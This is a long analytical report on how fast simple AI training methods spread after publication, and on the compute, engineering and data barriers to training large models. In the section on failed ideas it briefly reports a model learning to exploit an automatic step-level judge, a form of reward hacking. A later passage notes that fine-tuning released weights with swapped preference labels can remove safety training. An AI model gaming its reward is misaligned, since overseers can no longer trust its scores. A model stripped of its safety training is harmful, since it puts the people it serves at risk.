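$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \log \frac{p(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right]\right)\right]$$

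Here $y_+$ is the answer people preferred, $y_-$ is the one they rejected, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$.

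An appendix gives the loss as a Python function with seven lines of working code, along with the learning rate and batch size. A reader also needed a model's weights, some computing power, and a dataset of human preferences, and several such datasets were already public. In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarization and dialogue.

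This case complicates the formula from the previous section, which treated know-how and compute as things readers either have or lack. Direct preference optimisation reduced the know-how needed, and low-rank adaptation reduced the memory needed. Each paper therefore raised $e$ or $c$ for other people's earlier results, as well as supplying its own idea. A paper that only makes a known method easier can turn an execution-limited result into an idea-limited one, even though it may look harmless because it adds no new ability.

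### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explains how it was trained.

The method needs questions with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical solution or programming tasks with tests. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A simple rule gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, mainly for being right, and DeepSeek then compares it with the other attempts at the same question:

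$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four attempts out of 16 are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more likely and that of the others less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. As training went on, DeepSeek's model wrote longer working and began to go back over its own steps. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero and made R1 by adding further stages that mainly improved readability and general usefulness.

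The starting model matters because if all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about getting that question right. DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, produced no meaningful gains on AIME. It succeeded with larger models, up to one with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement learning and related data at $294,000, but that excludes the base model, which had cost it millions of dollars.

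### Copies of R1 within days

Three groups outside DeepSeek tried to repeat the work in public that January. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates their code repository to 21 January, one day after R1's release. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology posted their results on 25 January. On 28 January, SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported the start of a larger effort at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Open R1* contains a dated log of that project.

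| Group | Starting point | Reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Small open Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and two processors | R1-Zero's style of training, on Countdown and multiplication | General ability in mathematics or programming |
| Zeng and colleagues | An open Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights and 8,000 problems | Long working, self-checking and strong mathematics results | A model of R1's size or breadth |
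| Hugging Face | A similar 7-billion-weight model and 350,000 solutions written by R1 | A small model about as good as DeepSeek's own small version | The reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero and R1 |

The Berkeley run cost under $30, about a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek's bill. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described it as a replication of the R1 model, but Pan had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The run produced a model that was good at a number puzzle, but $30 is still enough for a reader who wants to find out whether the idea works.

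Both university groups had a head start. Pan and colleagues used an existing reinforcement learning library, and could hardly have put code online in a day without it. Zeng and colleagues had run many of their experiments before R1 came out, so they clearly had a good chance of getting the idea without the publication, and DeepSeek's paper gave them confirmation more than a method. The speed of the copying therefore makes the paper's contribution look larger than it was.

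The rest went slowly. On 26 May 2025, four months after starting, Hugging Face announced that it had finished the first of three steps, training a small model on R1's own solutions. Its model scored 52.7 per cent on AIME, against 51.3 per cent for DeepSeek's equivalent. The other two steps were to repeat the reinforcement learning and then the full sequence of stages, and by May 2026 the project's log still did not list either as complete. This does not prove that the work was too hard, since the team may have lost interest once better open models existed. But the public record shows the idea working on small models within days, and no full repeat of the training by this project after more than a year.

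### Somebody else had already trained the model

All four methods can be described in a paragraph or a few lines of mathematics, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found to be common among valuable insights. They also give quick feedback. A person who tries a new prompt on 100 questions knows within minutes whether it helps, and a puzzle-solving model shows progress within hours. Not all of them work on small models, however. Chain-of-thought prompting needed a large model, and it was cheap to try only because OpenAI had paid for one and was renting it out.

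Training a large language model from scratch is execution-limited work for nearly everyone, but none of these methods requires it. OpenAI had already done this work for people who used GPT-3 through its public interface. Alibaba had done it for the Berkeley and Hong Kong groups, which used the released weights of its Qwen models. Without access to those models, readers of the same papers would have understood the methods just as well but couldn't have used them.

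An interface gives a model's owner some control that open weights do not. OpenAI can see its customers' requests and refuse some of them. Low-rank adaptation and the two training methods need access to the weights, unless a company offers fine-tuning as a service. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that fine-tuning a public model can compromise its safety protections. The methods described here make such fine-tuning cheaper. The seven lines of code that train a model to prefer harmless answers will train it to prefer harmful ones if somebody swaps the labels in the data.

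Each release of a stronger open model makes many ideas easier to use at once, including some published years earlier. Whether a new training trick is idea-limited depends more on the best model readers can download than on the model used in the paper.

### Days, months or years

The dates for R1 support the claim that simple AI methods spread "within weeks", though some of those who copied R1 had already been working on the same thing. The dates for the other three methods support the claim less.

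Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their GPT-3 experiments in April and May, so outsiders were building on the method after about three months. That December, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) described several variants. Direct preference optimisation came out in May 2023, and Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, a well-known chat model, that October. By March 2025 the literature was large enough for *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

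Low-rank adaptation took longer still. It came out in June 2021, but hobbyists took it up for image generation only around the end of 2022, a few months after the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion became public. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) treated it as an established success. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of papers on the method was growing exponentially, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing supply of ready-made corrections on public websites. The method hardly changed in those years, but many more models became available to use it on.

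These dates record when people published or released something, which is later than when they first tried it, and someone who just pastes a sentence into a chatbot publishes nothing. For a hazardous trick, the first use matters more than the first citation, so the gaps are upper limits on how long a defender would have.

Some equally simple ideas took longer to have much effect. As Wei and colleagues acknowledged, researchers had trained models to write out intermediate steps as early as 2017. Methods that fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions go back at least to 2022, and DeepSeek had published the comparison formula used for R1 in 2024. These ideas seem to have needed stronger base models to work well. DeepSeek's explanation is consistent with this, since its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, and could therefore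 produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. A published idea can remain a minor result for years and then become powerful because somebody releases a better model.

### The simple ideas that failed

The four cases show that some methods that spread fast were simple. But they were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often simple methods spread fast. People remember "Let's think step by step" and forget the thousands of prompts that did nothing. A reviewer would need to know how many simple methods spread fast before concluding that simple ideas are hazardous to publish.

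The same papers report some of the failures. Rafailov and colleagues tested a rule even simpler than their own. It raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones, without the weighting in their loss. On summaries it produced gibberish, repeating the word "when" over and over. To test whether extra computation alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the working, and accuracy was about the same as with no working. Putting the working after the answer did not help either.

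DeepSeek described two larger disappointments. It tried rewarding individual steps of an argument, but found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the automatic judge. It also tried searching through possible continuations of a text the way Google DeepMind's AlphaGo searches through moves in Go. Text offers far more continuations than Go offers moves, and the search did not keep improving the model. Each idea can be stated in a sentence, and before the experiments both probably looked at least as promising as checking final answers.

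Hu and colleagues mentioned dozens of earlier attempts to make adaptation more efficient. One well-known approach inserts small extra layers into a model, which slowed GPT-2 by 20 to 30 per cent when it handled one short request at a time. Another trains an artificial prompt, but proved hard to optimise. People could copy all of these methods from published papers, but low-rank adaptation was the method that spread.

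This means that ease of use sets only an upper limit on how much harm a paper can do, because most ideas that are easy to use are not worth using. By the time authors submit a paper, however, they have run the experiments and know more about whether theirs is. An idea-limited result with strong evidence is much rarer than an idea-limited proposal, and it saves readers from trying all the proposals that fail.

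### Larger models gain more from the same idea

A simple idea that is available to everyone may still help some readers far more than others. DeepSeek trained three starting models of different sizes with much the same reinforcement learning, for roughly 10,000 steps each.

| Starting model | Weights | AIME 2024 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math | 7 billion | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 47.0% |
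| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 77.9% |

Size isn't the only difference between the models, since Alibaba made the first two and trained them on different data. The smallest model also did better than DeepSeek's first attempts at that scale would suggest, which suggests that the mathematics in its earlier training helped. Still, the group with the largest model gained the most from the method, just as only the largest models had gained from chain-of-thought prompting.

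Reasoning models also spread quickly between companies. Alibaba released a preview of one in November 2024, Google released an experimental one in December, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. All three came within six months of o1, although OpenAI had kept its method secret, and the first two came before DeepSeek's paper. For companies like these, news that reasoning training worked may have been more useful than any description of it. They also had the computers to apply it to their best models. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so established companies are likely to copy a newcomer's better training idea before the newcomer can match their compute.

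Publishing an idea that thousands of people can use on a laptop can therefore widen the gap between the strongest models and the rest, even though it improves both.

R1 is also evidence that this argument has limits. DeepSeek had fewer advanced chips than its American rivals, but R1 matched o1 on AIME (79.8 per cent to 79.2) four months after o1's first release. DeepSeek then released the weights for free, so anyone who wanted a strong reasoning model in February 2025 could download one without repeating any of the training. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of the following year's surge in open models to that release.

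## Training at large scale, where execution is the hard part

A group that trains a large language model from scratch has to make a thousand or more chips work as one machine for weeks, even if it has a full description of the design. Authors usually write little about this work, but Meta published a 114-page logbook of one attempt.

In late 2021 a team at Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, to match OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's design and main settings, so Meta had the idea but lacked a working model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical account. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company also released its training logbook to help other researchers build on the work.

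### Splitting the model across chips

Language models train on GPUs, chips that do a great many multiplications at once. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, noted that memory is almost always the limiting factor, because the whole model has to fit in the GPUs' memory. Training also takes far more memory than the weights alone. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which it should change), and 12 for the training algorithm's own records. For 175 billion weights that comes to

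$$175 \times 10^9 \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 2.8 \text{ terabytes}$$

Each of Meta's GPUs held 80 gigabytes, so the team needed at least 35 of them just to store the model and these records.

Finishing the training in a reasonable time takes many GPUs. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, gives the total computation as $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Each GPU managed 147 trillion operations a second, so one GPU would have needed about 93 years. Meta used 992, which could finish in 34 days if nothing went wrong.

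Engineers can divide the work in several ways, and they usually combine them:

- *Data parallelism* gives each group of GPUs different text, and the groups average their gradients after every step. In a *sharded* version, each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when it needs it.
- *Tensor parallelism* cuts each large matrix into pieces, so that several GPUs share one multiplication.
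- *Pipeline parallelism* puts successive layers of the model on different GPUs, which pass their results along.

Meta combined sharded data parallelism with tensor parallelism, which Nvidia's public Megatron-LM software already implemented. Even so, a bug in the tensor-parallel code spoiled some of the early test runs, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. A bug like this can make the model learn less well than it should without crashing the program, so the team has to notice the problem themselves.

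### Keeping the chips busy

GPUs that share a model spend time waiting for one another. In a pipeline, the last GPU has nothing to do until the first results arrive. If the pipeline has $p$ stages, and each chunk of text takes time $F$ on the way forward and $B$ on the way back, a standard schedule leaves every GPU idle for

$$(p-1)(F+B)$$

in each training step. With 16 stages, $F = 1$ and $B = 2$, that is 45 units of time. If the step contains 60 chunks, each GPU does 180 units of useful work, so it sits idle for 20 per cent of the time. Larger steps reduce the waste, but they can also make the model learn less from the same text.

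Meta's GPUs ran at 47 per cent of their theoretical peak, which was good for the time. The engineers wrote in the logbook that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. At that price, 33 days of training comes to about $2 million. A group that reached only half of Meta's speed because of poor engineering would pay twice as much for the same model.

The network matters as much as the chips. Imbue, an AI company that built its own cluster, found that a single slightly unreliable connection, out of more than 12,000, could slow the entire training run.

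### Broken machines and diverging runs

Hardware faults that a person with one GPU might never see become routine in a large cluster. A talk on sam.onl (2026) lists 419 failures in 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3, which used about 16,000 GPUs. The cluster averaged about eight failures a day, even though that rate works out to only one failure per GPU in nearly six years.

Since most of these failures stop the whole run, engineers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and everything else they need to resume. During the two months of OPT-175B's training, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Each time, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and went back to the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimated that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. By Lockwood's calculation,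 the job made progress only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

Some training runs fail even when every machine is working. The *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, normally falls during training, but sometimes it jumps and may not come back down. When this happened to OPT-175B, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

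Choosing which checkpoint to restart from took judgement. OPT-175B stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, a format that rounds very small gradients to zero. To compensate, the software multiplied the loss by a large factor, which it adjusted during training. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse and the activations in the model's last layer grew. They therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, which soon stopped making progress, and a newer version of Megatron-LM, which helped.

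Susan Zhang later described the project at a workshop, and Teague (2022) published unofficial notes of the talk in *Has It Trained Yet?*. The team had about ten false starts in the first month. It made its first full-scale attempt with its eleventh setup, then abandoned that setup for a twelfth. According to the notes, the team had also overlooked bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which covers a much wider range of numbers. A later group can avoid that mistake after reading one sentence, so some of what Meta learned with difficulty is easy to pass on.

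Other causes are still unclear. Google's engineers found that spikes in PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, seemed to come from particular batches of text, and they got past the spikes by restarting training from just before each one and skipping those batches. Marin, an open project, trained a model with 32 billion weights whose loss never returned to its old level after one spike. Its engineers tried skipping the step where the spike occurred and using a different training algorithm, but neither fixed the problem, and they wrote that they did not know why it had happened. Under Li and colleagues' definition, this kind of knowledge first becomes available at $R_2$, when somebody runs the experiment and sees the result.

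### Settings nobody can search for

A researcher can train a small model 50 times with different settings and keep the best version. With a large model at $2 million a run, even ten attempts would cost $20 million. Meta's team ran some smaller tests and then mostly used published settings, mainly GPT-3's.

Small training runs only partly predict the problems of large ones. Zhang said that many of the hardest problems, including instability, were difficult to reproduce at smaller scales. Instability also doesn't increase steadily with size, since a 66-billion-weight version of OPT was even less stable than the full model. Google's engineers tested PaLM's settings on a version with 62 billion weights, but still could not tell from this what learning rate to use at 540 billion.

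Meta's team also changed its settings during the run, mostly after arguing about them. Zhang acknowledged at the workshop that so much trial and error made full reproducibility a distant goal. The logbook records what the team did when the loss jumped in November 2021, but in another run the loss will jump at a different point and perhaps for a different reason.

### Cleaning the data

For OPT-175B, data was the easiest of the three barriers. The team combined existing collections of books, news, web pages and Reddit discussions into about 180 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then removed near-duplicates. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short fragments in two documents, the rule treated them as duplicates when

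$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \geq 0.95$$

In this ratio, the numerator is the number of fragments that both documents contain, and the denominator is the number in either. The Pile, a popular public collection, had particularly many duplicates. The team kept only the longest chain of replies from each Reddit discussion, which cut the Reddit data by about 66 per cent.

The data also affected the run's stability. Zhang and colleagues dropped several parts of the Pile because those parts made gradients spike in a test model with 1.3 billion weights. Another group could copy all of this from a page of text, which isn't true of the judgement about checkpoints.

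### What it cost to match GPT-3

In 2022, Ben Cottier compared nine language models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they resembled GPT-3 in design and purpose and were at least about as capable. He drew on public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, around 17 of whom had worked on large language models. The table gives his main estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

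| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because Meta had newer GPUs that could be up to six times as efficient. Better public software also made the job easier.

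The estimates of total compute are less certain than those for the final runs. Cottier assumed that a project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run, a range based on his own judgement and one industry researcher's opinion. That researcher would not have been shocked if a team learning from scratch used ten times as much compute on investigation as on the final run. The size of the core team depends on who is counted. Cottier counted 11 people from the contributions listed in the paper, which has 19 authors, while the notes of Zhang's talk mention five engineers.

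Cottier concluded that lack of access to compute had held groups back the most, followed by lack of expertise. He estimated that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 81. He thought the core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights, including making the runs efficient and debugging them. Data was much cheaper, at about $660,000 for GPT-3's raw text, and most of the ideas were public.

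The comparison with salaries probably understates the importance of skill. It leaves out the cost of recruiting, and a larger salary budget may not help a group that cannot persuade any experienced engineer to join.

### Trading money for skill

Money can make up for some missing skill. Cottier built a simple model of the trade-off, which amounts to

$$\text{budget} = \frac{K \times D}{U} \times C$$

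where $C$ is the cost of GPT-3's computation at list prices if every GPU ran at full speed, about $820,000 at 2022 prices. $K$ is total compute divided by the compute in the final run, so failed attempts raise it. $U$ is the fraction of the GPUs' peak speed that the team achieves. $D$ is the fraction of the list price that it pays, which Cottier set at 0.3 for an organisation with its own cluster.

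Suppose an inexperienced team rents GPUs at a discount ($D = 0.63$), runs them at 30 per cent of peak, and uses five times the compute of the final run. It needs about $8.6 million. A laboratory with its own cluster, 40 per cent of peak and $K = 3$ needs about $1.8 million for the same model.

Cottier concluded that a group with a total compute budget of about $2 million would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a group could make more mistakes and still succeed, and would need only about four people with two years of combined full-time experience on models of a billion weights or more. Both budgets are uncertain, with intervals of $0.5–5 million and $3–30 million. He was 70 per cent confident in the broad conclusions, and he acknowledged that speed does not really rise in proportion to experience.

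If a large enough budget lets a modest team succeed by trial and error, a rich reader's $e$ in the hazard formula is higher than the team's experience suggests. But money can't replace experience entirely, since even the $10 million version requires some people who have done similar work before.

French state agencies gave BLOOM, another model of about GPT-3's size, a computing grant worth roughly $3.4 million, but the organisers still had to find people who knew how to use the computer time. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the company assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees, and the Microsoft developers of a key software tool spent many weeks on the project's needs.

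An idea can also make compute less of a barrier to execution and data more of one. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that companies had been training models that were too large on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion weights could match GPT-3 with a third of the computation, but would need about 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion.

### What Google and DeepMind lacked

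GPT-3 was an execution-limited result for most readers, but Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model. Cottier found that they seemed to lack mainly the insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Once they knew about GPT-3's success, they built their own models.

The evidence for this comes partly from insiders. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that DeepMind had already begun to scale up its language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A former Google engineer said that Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but might not have made the work a priority. Two people's recollections cannot show exactly what either company would have done without GPT-3.

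Across all the cases, Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important accelerator, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training tools. He estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and on the predictable gains from size, another group would have taken about six months (with a range of 1 to 18) to discover either the abilities or the pattern. If that is right, publication mainly led the leading laboratories to make a decision sooner, and the technical details hardly mattered to them. Judging the GPT-3 paper by how few people could repeat the training would miss this effect.

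### Groups that did not try

Cottier was 85 per cent confident that in GPT-3's first two years, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million, or from a collaboration that included one. This fits the view that execution kept everyone else out, but some of the others may not have wanted to build such a model.

Besides Meta, the only group Cottier knew to have explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3 was EleutherAI, an independent research collective. By early 2022 it had trained a model with 20 billion weights. Two people did most of the work, using computers lent by a cloud company. Cottier wrote that the group had not been capable of replicating GPT-3 before then. It may also have held back partly by choice, so we can't be sure that its smaller model was the best it could have done. Likewise, any university or small company that never announced an attempt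 may have been able to replicate GPT-3 but chosen not to. Governments may also have trained models in secret.

It is also unclear whether Meta succeeded. Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on average when prompts contained no examples, but did worse when they contained some. After readers of Cottier's study pointed out that many users found OPT much worse in practice, he said he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. A well-funded team with the published design may therefore have reproduced GPT-3's test scores but not all of its usefulness, which would make the know-how barrier higher than Cottier's table suggests.

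### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, is a more recent case of a developer publishing a great deal of detail. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The full training took 2.788 million GPU hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour.

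The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and data and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU hours. Training the model took roughly nine times as much computation as GPT-3 but cost less than half of what Cottier estimated for GPT-3's final run.

But DeepSeek stated that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If total compute was two to five times the final run, as Cottier assumed for other developers, that compute cost $11–28 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put DeepSeek's investment in GPUs at more than $500 million in early 2025. Those GPUs also served other projects and customers, so that figure overstates the cost of one model. It is a better guide to what a newcomer would need to spend to be able to train such models regularly.

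Much of the report is about making training cheap. DeepSeek-V3 is a *mixture of experts*, meaning each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion weights for any one token. But the chosen experts may be on other machines, and without further work the GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

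DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training software from scratch. Their pipeline schedule, DualPipe, feeds text in from both ends of the pipeline and does calculations for one chunk while data for another is travelling between GPUs. In the example above, which has 16 stages like DeepSeek's pipeline, DualPipe's formula gives about 14 units of idle time instead of 45. But each GPU has to hold two copies of its share of the weights.

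They also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit ones. They found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the products. In a test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. They fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss then stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

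A reader can now learn about the rounding problem in a minute. The communication code is harder to transfer because DeepSeek designed it around its own network. Links inside each machine were about three times as fast as links between machines, so the engineers sent each token to at most four machines. A group with different hardware would have to work out its own version.

DeepSeek reported that it had no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. It had already tested much of the design on its previous model, V2, and the $5.6 million does not include the cost of that earlier work.

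### What others have reused

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from three companies trained a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. Prime Intellect managed the cluster of 2,048 GPUs, DatologyAI prepared the data, and Arcee AI worked with Prime Intellect on the model. They took several parts from DeepSeek and other public sources.

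| Part | What the team reused | What it still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert layers | DeepSeek's design and method of balancing the load | Find a new balancing rule after unstable early runs |
| Splitting text into tokens | DeepSeek's rules for words, and a published pattern for numbers | Replace the number pattern, which could take minutes on very long strings of digits |
| Training code | torchtitan, an open-source program | Search through versions of the underlying software for one that ran well on new chips |
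| Data | Public web pages and code | Generate more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text |

The balancing rule shows how a published method can work for its inventors and then cause trouble elsewhere. If a model sends most tokens to a few favourite experts, the others learn little. DeepSeek therefore gives each expert $i$ a bias $b_i$ that makes the model more or less likely to choose it, and adjusts the bias after every step:

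$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma \,\text{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that the expert received, $\bar{n}$ is the average, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The sign is +1 or −1, so the bias moves by the same amount whether the expert is 1 per cent or 90 per cent over the average. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this kept the biases jumping back and forth around the right values. They replaced the sign with

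$$\tanh\!\left(2\,\frac{\bar{n} - n_i}{\bar{n}}\right)$$

which shrinks as the load evens out. For an expert 1 per cent over the average, the adjustment is only a fiftieth of its maximum. They also smoothed the adjustments over time. The completed run had no loss spikes, but the team changed several things to stabilise it, so its explanation is still a hypothesis.

*Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), a set of slides by one of the engineers, lists random expert collapse among the problems and gives the solution as "one golden goose run". A software upgrade also slowed the team's training by 10 per cent. Yet he concluded that training a model of this kind in a month, on an unreliable cluster and with code the team had not written, had been "actually very pleasant", which few people would have said of training OPT-175B.

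Much of the routine know-how is now built into software or taught. For Llama 3, automation handled 99 per cent of recoveries from failure, according to sam.onl. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) now teaches checkpointing, automatic restarts and data preparation to people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. Cottier described the start of this in 2022 as a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools and datasets speeds up the spread of models.

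Compute has not followed the same course. Software can reduce the GPU hours a model needs, but a group still has to pay for thousands of GPUs, and the newest ones have faults that nobody has documented yet. Data has become a larger barrier. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many as the OPT team collected, and DatologyAI needed a separate computing system to generate the synthetic part. Diagnosing an instability that appears only at full size still depends on experienced people.

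All three barriers make it harder to repeat the training, but they matter much less once the developer releases the weights. Cottier estimated that one strong computer science graduate with three months to prepare could run BLOOM for a day and produce 150 million words for $240 in computing costs.

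## How much of AI progress comes from ideas that can be copied

A paper mainly passes on ideas. If better models came only from bigger clusters, a laboratory could publish every technique it used and hardly help a rival with a smaller cluster. The share of progress that comes from ideas therefore limits how hazardous it can be to publish them.

Several groups have tried to measure how much of AI progress comes from ideas that can be copied. They largely agree that compute matters most for the best models at any given time, but disagree about what makes up the rest.

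### Comparing 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

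Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its compute. The left side is the *log-odds* of the score, a scale on which 50 per cent is 0 and 73 per cent is 1. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models from one period, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The term $\nu_j$ is specific to developer $j$ and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term $\varepsilon_i$ captures whatever is specific to model $i$.

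Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. This makes it possible to convert the other terms into compute. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than equally large ones from the first, so shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was worth

$$10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

times as much compute. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much.

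By the same conversion, a paper with an idea that halves the compute needed would add roughly six points to the score of a model that would otherwise get 50 per cent. Everything the field shared in that period would add about 17 points to the same model. Published ideas are only part of that shared progress, which also includes better public data and tools.

### Why small models gain more from ideas

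Mertens and colleagues compared the best models from different times, and did the same for the smallest models that could pass a fixed score of 15 per cent. The table shows how much each factor added to the log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
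| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30 to 85 per cent while compute rose about 5,000-fold. Shared progress contributed a much smaller gain, 7.5-fold, and compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute explained 77 per cent of the best model's performance at the start and 88 per cent at the end.

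In the second comparison, the score hardly changed, but the compute needed to reach it fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. So an idea adds little to what the largest laboratory can do, but it can make an existing ability available to someone with a much smaller budget.

Part of this contrast comes from how the pairs were chosen. The top scorer in any period is likely to have used a lot of compute, and the smallest model to pass a threshold is bound to be efficient. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in scores, and the equation left 47 per cent unexplained.

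Both comparisons also depend on uncertain compute figures. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the study used an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the other terms stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9. The unexplained −1.3 would shrink to −0.5, which is weak evidence that the estimate is too high. Minitron's figure may be too low. Nvidia made Minitron by trimming a larger model and training it on that model's outputs, but the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

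### The eight-month estimate

The most widely used measure of progress in ideas comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They looked at how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation in which both the model and its training data become more effective at a steady rate each year. The fitted rate implies that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

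That pace would make training about 22,000 times as efficient over the nine years from 2014. Compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to scale. They were cautious about the 22,000 figure because no gain in their dataset was even half that large. Their method also counts anything that improved over time, including cleaner training data, as algorithmic progress.

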